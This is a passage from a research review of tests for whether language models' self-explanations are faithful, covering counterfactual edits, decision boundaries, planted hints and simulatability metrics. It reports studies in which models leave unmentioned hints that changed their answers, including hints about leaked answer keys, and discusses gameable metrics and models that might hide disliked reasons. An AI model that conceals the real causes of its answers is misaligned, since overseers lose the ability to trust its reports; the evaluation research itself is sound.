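If the same model is good at one form and bad at another, it is natural to ask whether training on one form helps with the rest. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Nobody has a stock of true explanations to train on, so they made likely ones:

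1. Blank out each word of a text in turn and record how far the probability of the model's answer falls.
2. Take the word with the largest fall. That word is the word list.
3. Blank it out in the text. The result is the redaction.
4. Have the model fill the gap with a word that suits its second most likely answer. The result is the edited input.

They trained a separate model on each form of explanation. They also changed the criterion for passing, so that an explanation of any form passed only if it changed the model's answer. In most tests, an explanation could blank out or alter only one word. They excluded explanations that would have passed unfairly, such as edited inputs that contained the name of the target label. The table gives the larger model's results on the sentiment of tweets.

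| Form | Passed before training | Passed after training | Constructed examples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Edited input | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

The trained model's pass rate of 25.5% is close to the highest possible for one-word lists. Doi and colleagues tried blanking out every word in a sample of training tweets, and found that blanking out the most influential one changed the answer in only 30.4% of the tweets. No one-word list could have passed for the rest. These tweets have only two possible labels, so if blanking out at least one word changes the answer, blanking out the most influential word does too. Edited inputs don't have this limit, because a new word can add its own sentiment.

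Training helped in most other cases, but on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's pass rate for edited inputs fell from 24.3% to 19.2%. Training on the correct labels instead of on explanations often had little effect or made the explanations worse, so the gains didn't come simply from more practice at the task.

The gains also carried over between forms. A model trained on word lists for tweets got better at redactions and edited inputs for tweets, though it hadn't practised either. Word lists improved most reliably on other tasks. After the same training, their pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and by 4.4 points on sorting news by topic. Word lists were also the only form that improved consistently when the model could name several words.

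Doi and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's general ability to explain itself faithfully. A more modest interpretation is that the model learned to find influential words. All three kinds of training example came from the same influential word, so a model that learned to find that word would do better on every form of explanation. That would still be a useful skill, and the model doesn't seem to have memorised a list, since its successful explanations named words such as "hate" and "can't" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. The improvement is weaker evidence about explanations that don't depend on finding one word.

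### Valid edits and small edits

An edited input is *valid* if it changes the model's answer as intended, and *minimal* if no smaller change would have done so. Randl and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, want both because the more an edit changes the input, the less the result has to do with the original case, until it no longer explains that case.

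Finding the smallest edit that changes its answer is difficult for a model, because it has to predict roughly where the answer would switch. A valid edit of any size is easy to produce, since "I hated every minute of this film" works for any positive review. A small edit that doesn't have to change the answer is also easy, since the model can just alter a comma.

Even an edit that satisfies both conditions can be unhelpful to the person who asked for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can be so sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation that removing a comma changes the output. In that case, removing the comma may well be the minimal valid edit. It would accurately explain the output and suggest that the answer was fragile, but it wouldn't show how the model assessed the film.

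Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models' edited inputs often weren't valid, and solved this by sampling many varied candidates and checking each one. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values. It's a good way to give users explanations that work. But because the check filters out invalid edits, the share of valid edits among those that remain doesn't measure how well the model can predict its own behaviour.

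Minimality is much harder to check than validity. To show that an edit was minimal, an evaluator has to know that no smaller edit would have worked, and there are far too many possible film reviews to test them all.

### A decision boundary known at every point

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. Their income task gives the model a person's age and education and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked the model about every one, which gave them its whole *decision boundary*, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. They did the same for house prices (1,600 possible houses) and heart disease (1,936 possible patients).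 The model's own answers are the standard, so it doesn't matter whether it is right about incomes.

They then asked the model to edit each input so that its answer would change. They could look up the result in the list of answers they already had. They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which is the average change across the features, each as a fraction of that feature's range. For inputs $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features,

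$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

If $z^*$ is the nearest input that gets the other answer, the *excess distance* of an edit is $d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$.

For example, suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140, and the smallest edit that would change the prediction is lowering the pressure to 130. The model instead offers an edited input with a pressure of 110. Blood pressure is one of four features and ranges from 110 to 180, so the offered edit has a distance of (30/70)/4, or about 0.11, while the smallest edit has a distance of (10/70)/4, or about 0.04. The offered edit is valid, but its excess distance is about 0.07. A doctor who took it literally would think the patient's pressure had to fall three times as far as necessary to change the prediction.

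Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models with two prompts. One asked for an edit that would change the answer, and the other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, with excess distance averaged over the valid edits only.

| Task | Valid, plain prompt | Excess distance, plain prompt | Valid, "smallest edit" prompt | Excess distance, "smallest edit" prompt |
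|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, o3's edits always changed its answer but were much larger than necessary. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it gave the largest house in the dataset, with the most floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. With the other prompt, most of its edits were too small to change the answer. The low excess distances in the last column overstate how well these small edits worked, because they only succeed when the original input is already close to the boundary, and the average leaves out most of the failures.

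The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest edit. Across all models and tasks, that prompt produced an exactly minimal edit 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the plain prompt.

Most of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits don't seem to come from unstable answers near the boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 ways for this model, and 91.4% of the failed edits failed with every wording. Trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain the results either, at least for the reasoning models, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs every time in a separate test.

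The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering gave a better clue. In 30 randomly chosen cases, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input, and it often described its decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and some of the predictions were wrong. The model seems to have been unable to locate its decision boundary, even when told to predict its answers.

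### Ten Llama and Qwen models

Real reviews are messier than tables of ages and incomes, but they may be easier to edit because the words that carry the sentiment are often obvious. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other.

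Validity was much higher in larger models. On film reviews, the smallest Llama changed its own answer in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. The Qwen models went from 12% to 87%. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of their models already had close to 100% validity with the plain prompt.

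The larger models' results in this study are harder to reconcile, because their edits were valid even though the prompt asked for minimal changes. Part of the reason is probably how edit size was measured. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked, and they say they can't claim the edits were truly minimal. Replacing "dull" with "superb" takes about as many keystrokes as replacing it with "decent", but it moves the review much further. In a table of house prices, every step past the boundary adds to the distance, whereas in a film review the model can go well past it by changing one word. Some edits were also simply large. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews averaged 22% of the text.

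The study also tried asking the model for a word list first and then letting it change only words on that list. This usually gave smaller edits, which overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked in the texts. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their detailed results are more mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, the word list raised validity in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. It lowered validity on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, even though their edits overlapped more with the marked evidence.

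Letting the model see its original answer while it wrote the edit helped more often, giving the highest validity in 12 of the 20 combinations. The check that comes afterwards still needs a fresh conversation.

### Three scores without a common scale

The three pass rates count different events, so the highest one doesn't necessarily show which form of explanation is most faithful for a given model. Madsen and colleagues make roughly this comparison. A word list or a redaction passes when the model stops answering, while an edited input passes when the model gives one particular answer. A model that rarely declines to answer will therefore do badly on word lists and redactions and may do very well on edited inputs, regardless of how faithful its explanations are.

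Doi and colleagues come closer to a common test, because they require the answer to change for every form of explanation. The larger model scored 25.5% for word lists and 59.5% for edited inputs, but its edited inputs weren't necessarily more than twice as faithful, because only the word lists had a ceiling of about 30%. The scores also cover different texts, since each form has its own rules for excluding explanations that don't follow the instructions.

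Evaluators could try to correct for this by scaling each score between a floor, such as the pass rate of random words, and a ceiling, the best rate that any explanation of that form could reach. They should probably report floors and ceilings anyway. The scaled scores would share a range but still wouldn't measure the same thing, because a good word list and a good edited input can involve different words. For example, a model can make the review "The film was good" negative by inserting "not", which can't appear in a list of the important words in the original.

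Teofili and colleagues checked how often the words that a model changed in its edited input were also among those it had scored as most important. For individual words, the average overlap was never above 5% for any of their three models. Some of that disagreement must come from bad explanations, since many failed their own tests, but we can't tell which ones from the overlap. They score the two forms separately. For importance scores, they remove the top-ranked parts of the records step by step and measure how well the model still performs, so lower is better. For edited inputs, they measure the share that change the answer, so higher is better.

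Comparing explanations of the same form is safer. An evaluator can compare two models' word lists if the lists are the same length, the texts are the same, and each model's rate appears next to its rate for random words. For edited inputs, the evaluator should report validity and edit size together, because a model can improve either one by doing worse on the other.

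## Testing free-text reasons by planting a known cause

A free-text reason isn't part of the input, so an evaluator can't blank it out. Turning it into a new input is difficult, and the method differs from task to task. Planting a cause avoids both problems. The evaluator adds something to the input that changes the answer, and so knows one thing that the new answer depends on. An explanation of the new answer should mention what was added.

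1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a hint, run the model again in a fresh conversation, and record the new answer and its explanation.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

### From inserted words to hints

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using versions of T5, a small language model, that they had trained to answer questions and explain the answers. In one example, the model read about a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra and judged the statement "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", meaning that the text neither implied the statement nor ruled it out. When the researchers added the word "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction". The new answer was sensible because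 the suit was black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which didn't mention blue.

Atanasova and colleagues looked for such words by having a second model propose insertions and by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. In the worst setup on each of three datasets, 37% to 59% of the inputs had at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. They warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They were searching for failures, and a longer search would have found more. An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text. They assume that this is rare but did not check.

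In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published the same year, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted larger causes and tested chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They suggested an answer to the model, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always A. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

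Later researchers used hints of this kind on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights.

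Young used 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model chose the hinted option with the hint and a different option without it, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. So the higher figure is poor evidence that reasoning models became more open about using hints between the two studies. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers might have switched even without one. Repeating the questions with a neutral sentence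 in place of the hint would show how many.

### What counts as a mention

Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and used a panel of three other models to judge the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
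|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is this option. | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key. | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option. | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key. | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a model can easily mention the professor without giving that opinion as its reason. For example, it might write "The professor thinks it's C, but I should check", and then argue its way to C. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet 4 might not. If the evaluator wants to know whether the explanation gives the hint as a cause, the question put to Sonnet 4 is the better test.

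The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the reasoning, the final answer or both as the explanation. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the two texts separately for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of its 819 final answers, so someone who read only those answers would not have learned about the hints.

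Keyword matching is imprecise because some of the keywords can turn up in ordinary reasoning about a question. Young's list for the earlier-conversation hint includes "consistent", for example, and the list for the grader hint includes "evaluation". Reasoning is usually much longer than the final answer and so has more chances of an accidental match, which means the gap between the two is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

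### Mentions of causes that did nothing

All these rates leave out the insertions that had no effect. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, noticed that a model could therefore get a perfect score by copying its whole input into every explanation. Its explanations would mention every cause, but they would also include the words that made no difference, so a reader couldn't tell which words had mattered.

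Their solution was to keep all the insertions and measure whether the explanations mention the effective ones more often. To measure how much an insertion affected the model, they used the *total variation distance* between its probabilities for the possible answers before the insertion ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x) - Q(x)|$$

In one example, the researchers gave Llama 2 70B a text about a carriage pulled by four horses and asked it to classify the statement that the horses were scrawny. It gave 75% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction". After they changed "horses" to "joyous horses", it gave 4.9% to "neutral" and 94.4% to "contradiction", a distance of 0.70. Its explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as mentioning the added word.

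The *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) is the correlation, across many insertions, between this distance and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that mentions have no linear relationship to the size of the insertion's effect. Because CCT uses the distance, it also counts large effects that don't change the answer. It treats an insertion that raises an option from 1% to 49% as having a much larger effect than one that raises it from 49% to 51%, although only the second may change the model's choice.

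Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), the researchers therefore replaced the distance with a second yes-or-no variable, which is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two such variables is the *phi coefficient*, so they call this version the phi-CCT. An evaluator can compute it from four counts:

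| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | $a$ | $b$ |
| Answer stayed the same | $c$ | $d$ |

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the answer. One model mentions 15 of those 20, and also mentions 20 of the 80 that had no effect. Then $a = 15$, $b = 5$, $c = 20$ and $d = 60$, so

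$$\phi = \frac{15 \times 60 - 5 \times 20}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 35 \times 65}} = \frac{800}{1908} \approx 0.42$$

A wordier model mentions 19 of the 20 effective insertions and 76 of the 80 others. The numerator is now $19 \times 4 - 1 \times 76 = 0$, so phi is 0. On the original count, the wordier model scores 95% and the other model 75%. But the wordier model mentions 95% of both groups, so its explanations don't help a reader tell which insertions had an effect.

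Siegel and colleagues found something close to this in their 2024 experiments. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted 24.1% of the insertions that changed its answer, its best result on any of the three datasets, but its CCT was 0.083, its worst. On pairs of sentences like the one about the horses, its explanations omitted 29.3% of such insertions, but its CCT was 0.411. The explanations for the multiple-choice questions were long and often repeated large parts of the question.

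Like the original count, Young's acknowledgment rates cover only hints that worked, so they don't show how often a model would credit a hint that had made no difference. Sonnet 4's stricter question only partly makes up for this.

### Length, size and gaming across 75 models

Siegel and colleagues ran the phi-CCT and the older tests on 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. The phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original count accounted for only 9%. An evaluator without access to probabilities therefore loses little by using the phi-CCT instead of the CCT.

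Both correlations depend heavily on how often the insertions change the answer, and random adjectives and adverbs rarely change it. On a task of picking the sentence that violates common sense, they changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer in only 1.4% of cases. When effective insertions are that rare, nearly all the errors a model can make are mentions of insertions that didn't change the answer, and long explanations contain more of these. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

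| Style | Effective insertions mentioned | Other insertions mentioned | Phi if 2% of insertions change the answer | Phi if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 90% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The explanations in each row are equally good in both columns, but the ranking reverses. Qwen 2.5 72B had a higher CCT and phi-CCT when Siegel and colleagues asked it for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. Much of the difference arises because effective insertions are rare, so the scores alone don't show that short explanations are more faithful.

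They therefore proposed a third metric, F-AUROC. The evaluator asks for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots a point for each. The vertical axis is the share of effective insertions that the explanations mention, and the horizontal axis is the share of ineffective insertions that they mention. The score is the area under the outer boundary of the points, where 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about which insertions were effective and 1 is perfect. If the two styles in the table came from one model, that model would score about 0.81 whether the insertions changed 2% of its answers or 50%.

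Siegel and colleagues also formalised the trick of copying the input. They call a metric $\alpha$-gameable if a model can score $\alpha$ on it when the model's mentions are statistically independent of the insertions' effects. The original count is 1-gameable, the worst possible result. They proved that such a model's expected score is at most 0 on either correlation and at most 0.5 on F-AUROC, the lowest score that F-AUROC allows.

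These proofs rule out only the crudest strategy. The researchers worry that a model trained on both such a metric and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would dislike the real reason. These exceptions might barely lower its average score.

Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, and all the metrics rose with accuracy on the task. Young, however, found almost no relationship between acknowledgment and the number of parameters a model uses for each word. The two results are compatible because Young compared 12 models from nine families, which differed in many aspects of training as well as in size. The tasks also differed. Siegel and colleagues point out that on ordinary common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would find plausible. A larger model could then do well partly by being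 better at giving sensible reasons. A model might have learned not to mention using a leaked answer key, so the trend across sizes may not hold in that case.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the reasoning process behind an answer. An insertion test only compares outputs, so it can show at most that a model is consistent with itself. The model might produce its answers and explanations with different parts of its network, and the two might match because it has learned which explanations usually go with which answers. A deceptive model might also make them match on purpose. They therefore argue that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient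 for faithfulness.

They also ran several published tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results varied widely between tests. On pairs of sentences, Llama 2 7B passed between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed 100% of the time when the researchers planted a suggested answer, because the suggestions didn't change its answers and the test counted an unchanged answer as a pass.

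The spread of scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of these tests insert words into the question and others cut short or corrupt the model's reasoning, so they test different claims and needn't agree. GPT-2's perfect score comes from a fault in the scoring, which an evaluator can fix by excluding cases where the answer stayed the same. Neither point answers the main objection, which would apply even if every test agreed.

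Siegel and colleagues reply that if an insertion changes the model's probabilities, the model's reasoning process depends on that text in that context, and the evaluator can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside the network doesn't guarantee a better test. One well-known method was meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model "knows" that a statement is false, but later researchers found that it often picked up unrelated features.

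Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It needs no edited inputs and brings the evaluator somewhat closer to the model's workings, but they concede that it still measures self-consistency.

The reply seems good enough for functional explanations. "It answered 'contradiction' because the suit was blue" implies that the answer depended on the word "blue", and the evaluator has measured that dependence by experiment instead of asking the model about it. But Parcalabescu and Frank are right that no insertion test can confirm the same sentence as an account of the steps between the question and the answer.

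They make another criticism that does apply to functional explanations. A model may not recognise a planted feature, such as a run of worked examples whose answer is always A, and we shouldn't expect it to report what it doesn't recognise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly interprets many omissions as signs of an incomplete summary, and suggests using other tests alongside hints. A failed hint test shows that the explanation left out a cause, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false, because the reasons the model did give may be real.

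### Two accounts of the same silence

Suppose that a cue changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes two possible accounts. The model may have constructed a plausible story from the question and the answer without using the cue, or the cue may have influenced the explanation without being named in it. The explanation would omit the cue in either case, so reading more explanations can't show which account is right.

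Eftekharizadeh tested small models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong. Without the sentence, three of the models chose it about 22% of the time. Adding the sentence raised that rate by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B. So in about three-quarters of the cases where a model agreed with the expert, it would have chosen a different option without the sentence.

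The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, in the same order. Eftekharizadeh searched for missed mentions and found eight among 8,464 explanations, including those of a fourth model. A limit of 48 tokens (words or parts of words) had cut off seven of the eight just before they named the expert. Longer explanations might have named the expert more often.

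Qwen3-8B also named the expert less often when it followed the cue (3.1% of cases) than when it resisted (16.7%), the reverse of what faithful explanations would show. This pattern would give a negative phi coefficient, but a test that counted only successful cues would have missed it.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether the cue influenced the explanations by examining the network while it processed the request for an explanation. Three kinds of evidence at first suggested an influence, but each needed a control that removed the information about which option the expert had chosen and kept as much else as possible the same.

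| Favourable evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components of the network carried much of the cue's effect on the explanation. | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The chosen components carried 1.85 times as much as the random ones. The minimum set in advance was 2. |
| Activations copied from the answering stage changed the model's predictions for the explanation. | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option | The change was 0.194 with the original activations and 0.189 with the others. |
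| A direction in Llama-3.2-3B's activations encoded the expert's choice, and erasing it changed the predictions. | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | Erasing the scrambled direction had 61% to 76% of the effect. |

The third result came closest to succeeding. The direction predicted differences in the activations closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. An evaluator who used only the random direction for comparison might have concluded that the explanation relied on the cue. But erasing the scrambled direction, which had no information about the expert's real choice, produced most of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that it must produce less than half. Erasing the original direction also had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

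A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the criterion on one of two interventions. However, the edit along the real direction was roughly three times as large as that along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as that along the random one, which could explain its larger effect.

When a control fails like this, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the cue's influence on the explanation is "not established". The failed control removes a reason to believe in the influence but provides little evidence against it. The experiments covered only certain layers, positions and kinds of edit, and the cue might act through several positions at once or through a nonlinear pattern that these edits would leave intact. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which may not be the layer where the model uses it. Even for the copied activations, the margin of error allowed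 for an effect about 2% as large as the natural one. To show that the influence was absent, a researcher would have to test every plausible route sensitively enough to detect a small effect.

Someone who only wants to predict the model doesn't need to settle this. Under either account, the explanation leaves out the expert's influence on the answer, so the reader won't expect the answer to change when the expert's opinion is removed. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to fix the explanations. If the cue already influences them, the developer might only have to get the model to mention it.

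### Causes that nobody planted

An insertion test can catch an omission, but it barely tests the reasons the model does give. Suppose the evaluator changes "Do dolphins swim?" to "Do grey dolphins swim?" and the model still answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The explanation correctly leaves out "grey", but the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model follows the rule about aquatic animals. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that even an illogical explanation would get full credit if it contained the right words.

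Some variants do test the stated reason. Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanations, because a sufficient reason should lead the model to the same answer again. When the task was to spot the sentence that violates common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed this test. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead contradicts the explanation, which should shift the model's answer if the explanation is faithful. These methods depend on how well the evaluator turns the explanation into an input. Atanasova and colleagues needed separate rules for each dataset and couldn't find any for the third.

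Evaluators can also plant causes in the model's own reasoning instead of the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting instructions to leave Einstein out of the answer. The reason given in one is that he is human and the model hates humans, while another gives the milder reason that pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The extreme version tests whether a model will admit to a motive that looks bad.

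A more serious limit of all the planting methods is that they test only causes the evaluator thought to plant. Most planted causes have been single adjectives or adverbs, or sentences that recommend a wrong answer, which are easy to insert and to look for in an explanation. A bias learned in training may be weaker than an expert's opinion, as Eftekharizadeh notes, and may not correspond to any particular words in the prompt.

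Results for one planted cause may not hold for another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that has learned to report hints may be no better at reporting anything else. If the evaluator varies only the professor's opinion, a model that chose an option because it was the longest could omit the option's length from its explanation and still pass every test. Finding such a cause takes an investigation that starts from the behaviour.

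## Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An insertion test covers only one cause, which the evaluator picks. To test the reasons an explanation gives, an evaluator can show it to someone, ask them to predict how the model will answer other questions, and compare the predictions with the model's answers. This test of simulatability works for any explanation a reader can understand, so it is the main candidate for a single measure across kinds of explanation.

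The prediction test also works on models that ignore planted hints. A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions a hint that changed the model's answer, so it can't be used if hints never change the answer. In a blog post about *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore planted hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models still follow hints. The training hints in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) changed 35% of the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

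### Precision and generality

In 2023, Chen and colleagues turned the idea into two metrics for free-text explanations. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation $e$, and then predicts the model's answer to a counterfactual $x'$. Call the prediction $h_e(x')$ and the model's actual answer $M(x')$. If the explanation implies nothing about a counterfactual, the reader skips it. The rest form a set $C^*$. *Precision* is the share of this set that the reader predicts correctly:

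$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = M(x')]$$

*Generality* is how varied the set is, measured as one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of its members:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'')$$

For example, the explanation "all aquatic animals swim" implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether starfish, oysters and corals swim. If it answers yes, yes and no, the precision is 2/3. One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures is the share of words that two questions have in common, leaving out words like "do". "Do starfish swim?" and "Do oysters swim?" share one word out of three. Every other pair here has the same overlap, so the generality is one minus 1/3, or 2/3.

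This measure of generality can count new wording as new content. For example, "Can a sea star move through water?" shares no words with "Do starfish swim?", although it is nearly the same question. Chen and colleagues also used a measure that compares numerical representations of the sentences, which should reduce this problem. None of their measures of generality correlated with precision, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

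Readers don't always agree on what an explanation implies. When a model justified its answer that a monkey would not outlive a human by giving the average lifespan of each, some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Others objected that it gave no information about turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation entails one, using common sense to fill gaps. If the question is whether pigs can use chopsticks, "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes, but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't entail an answer. Even with this rule, agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49).

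On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. When Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had *not* chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the metric can be used to distinguish good explanations from terrible ones. But nobody measured how well readers would have predicted the model's answers without an explanation, so we don't know how much the good ones helped. The 38.2% can't serve as that baseline because explanations for the answer the model didn't choose mislead readers, which pushes precision below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

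### Prediction with and without the explanation

A two-phase design supplies the missing baseline:

1. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual.
2. The predictor sees all this again together with the explanation, and makes a second prediction.
3. The evaluator runs the model on the counterfactual and scores both predictions.

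The *simulatability gain* is the difference in accuracy between the two phases. An explanation that doesn't change the first guess scores zero, even when that guess is right.

Gains are hard to compare when the baselines differ, because a predictor who is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result *Normalized Simulatability Gain*:

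$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A score of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. That is a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so the NSG is 35.6%.

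Normalising affects comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised prediction accuracy by 8.1 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7.4, yet both models have an NSG of 28.4%. Claude's answers were easier to predict without explanations, so its explanations had less room to improve accuracy.

If the baseline leaves out the model's original answer, the explanation also gets credit for information that the answer alone provides. When Mayne and colleagues hid both the answer and the explanation in the first phase, Qwen 3 0.6B showed the largest gain in its family, although it has the lowest NSG in the main results. The model gave the same answer to almost everything, so seeing a single answer was very informative.

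### Results for 18 models

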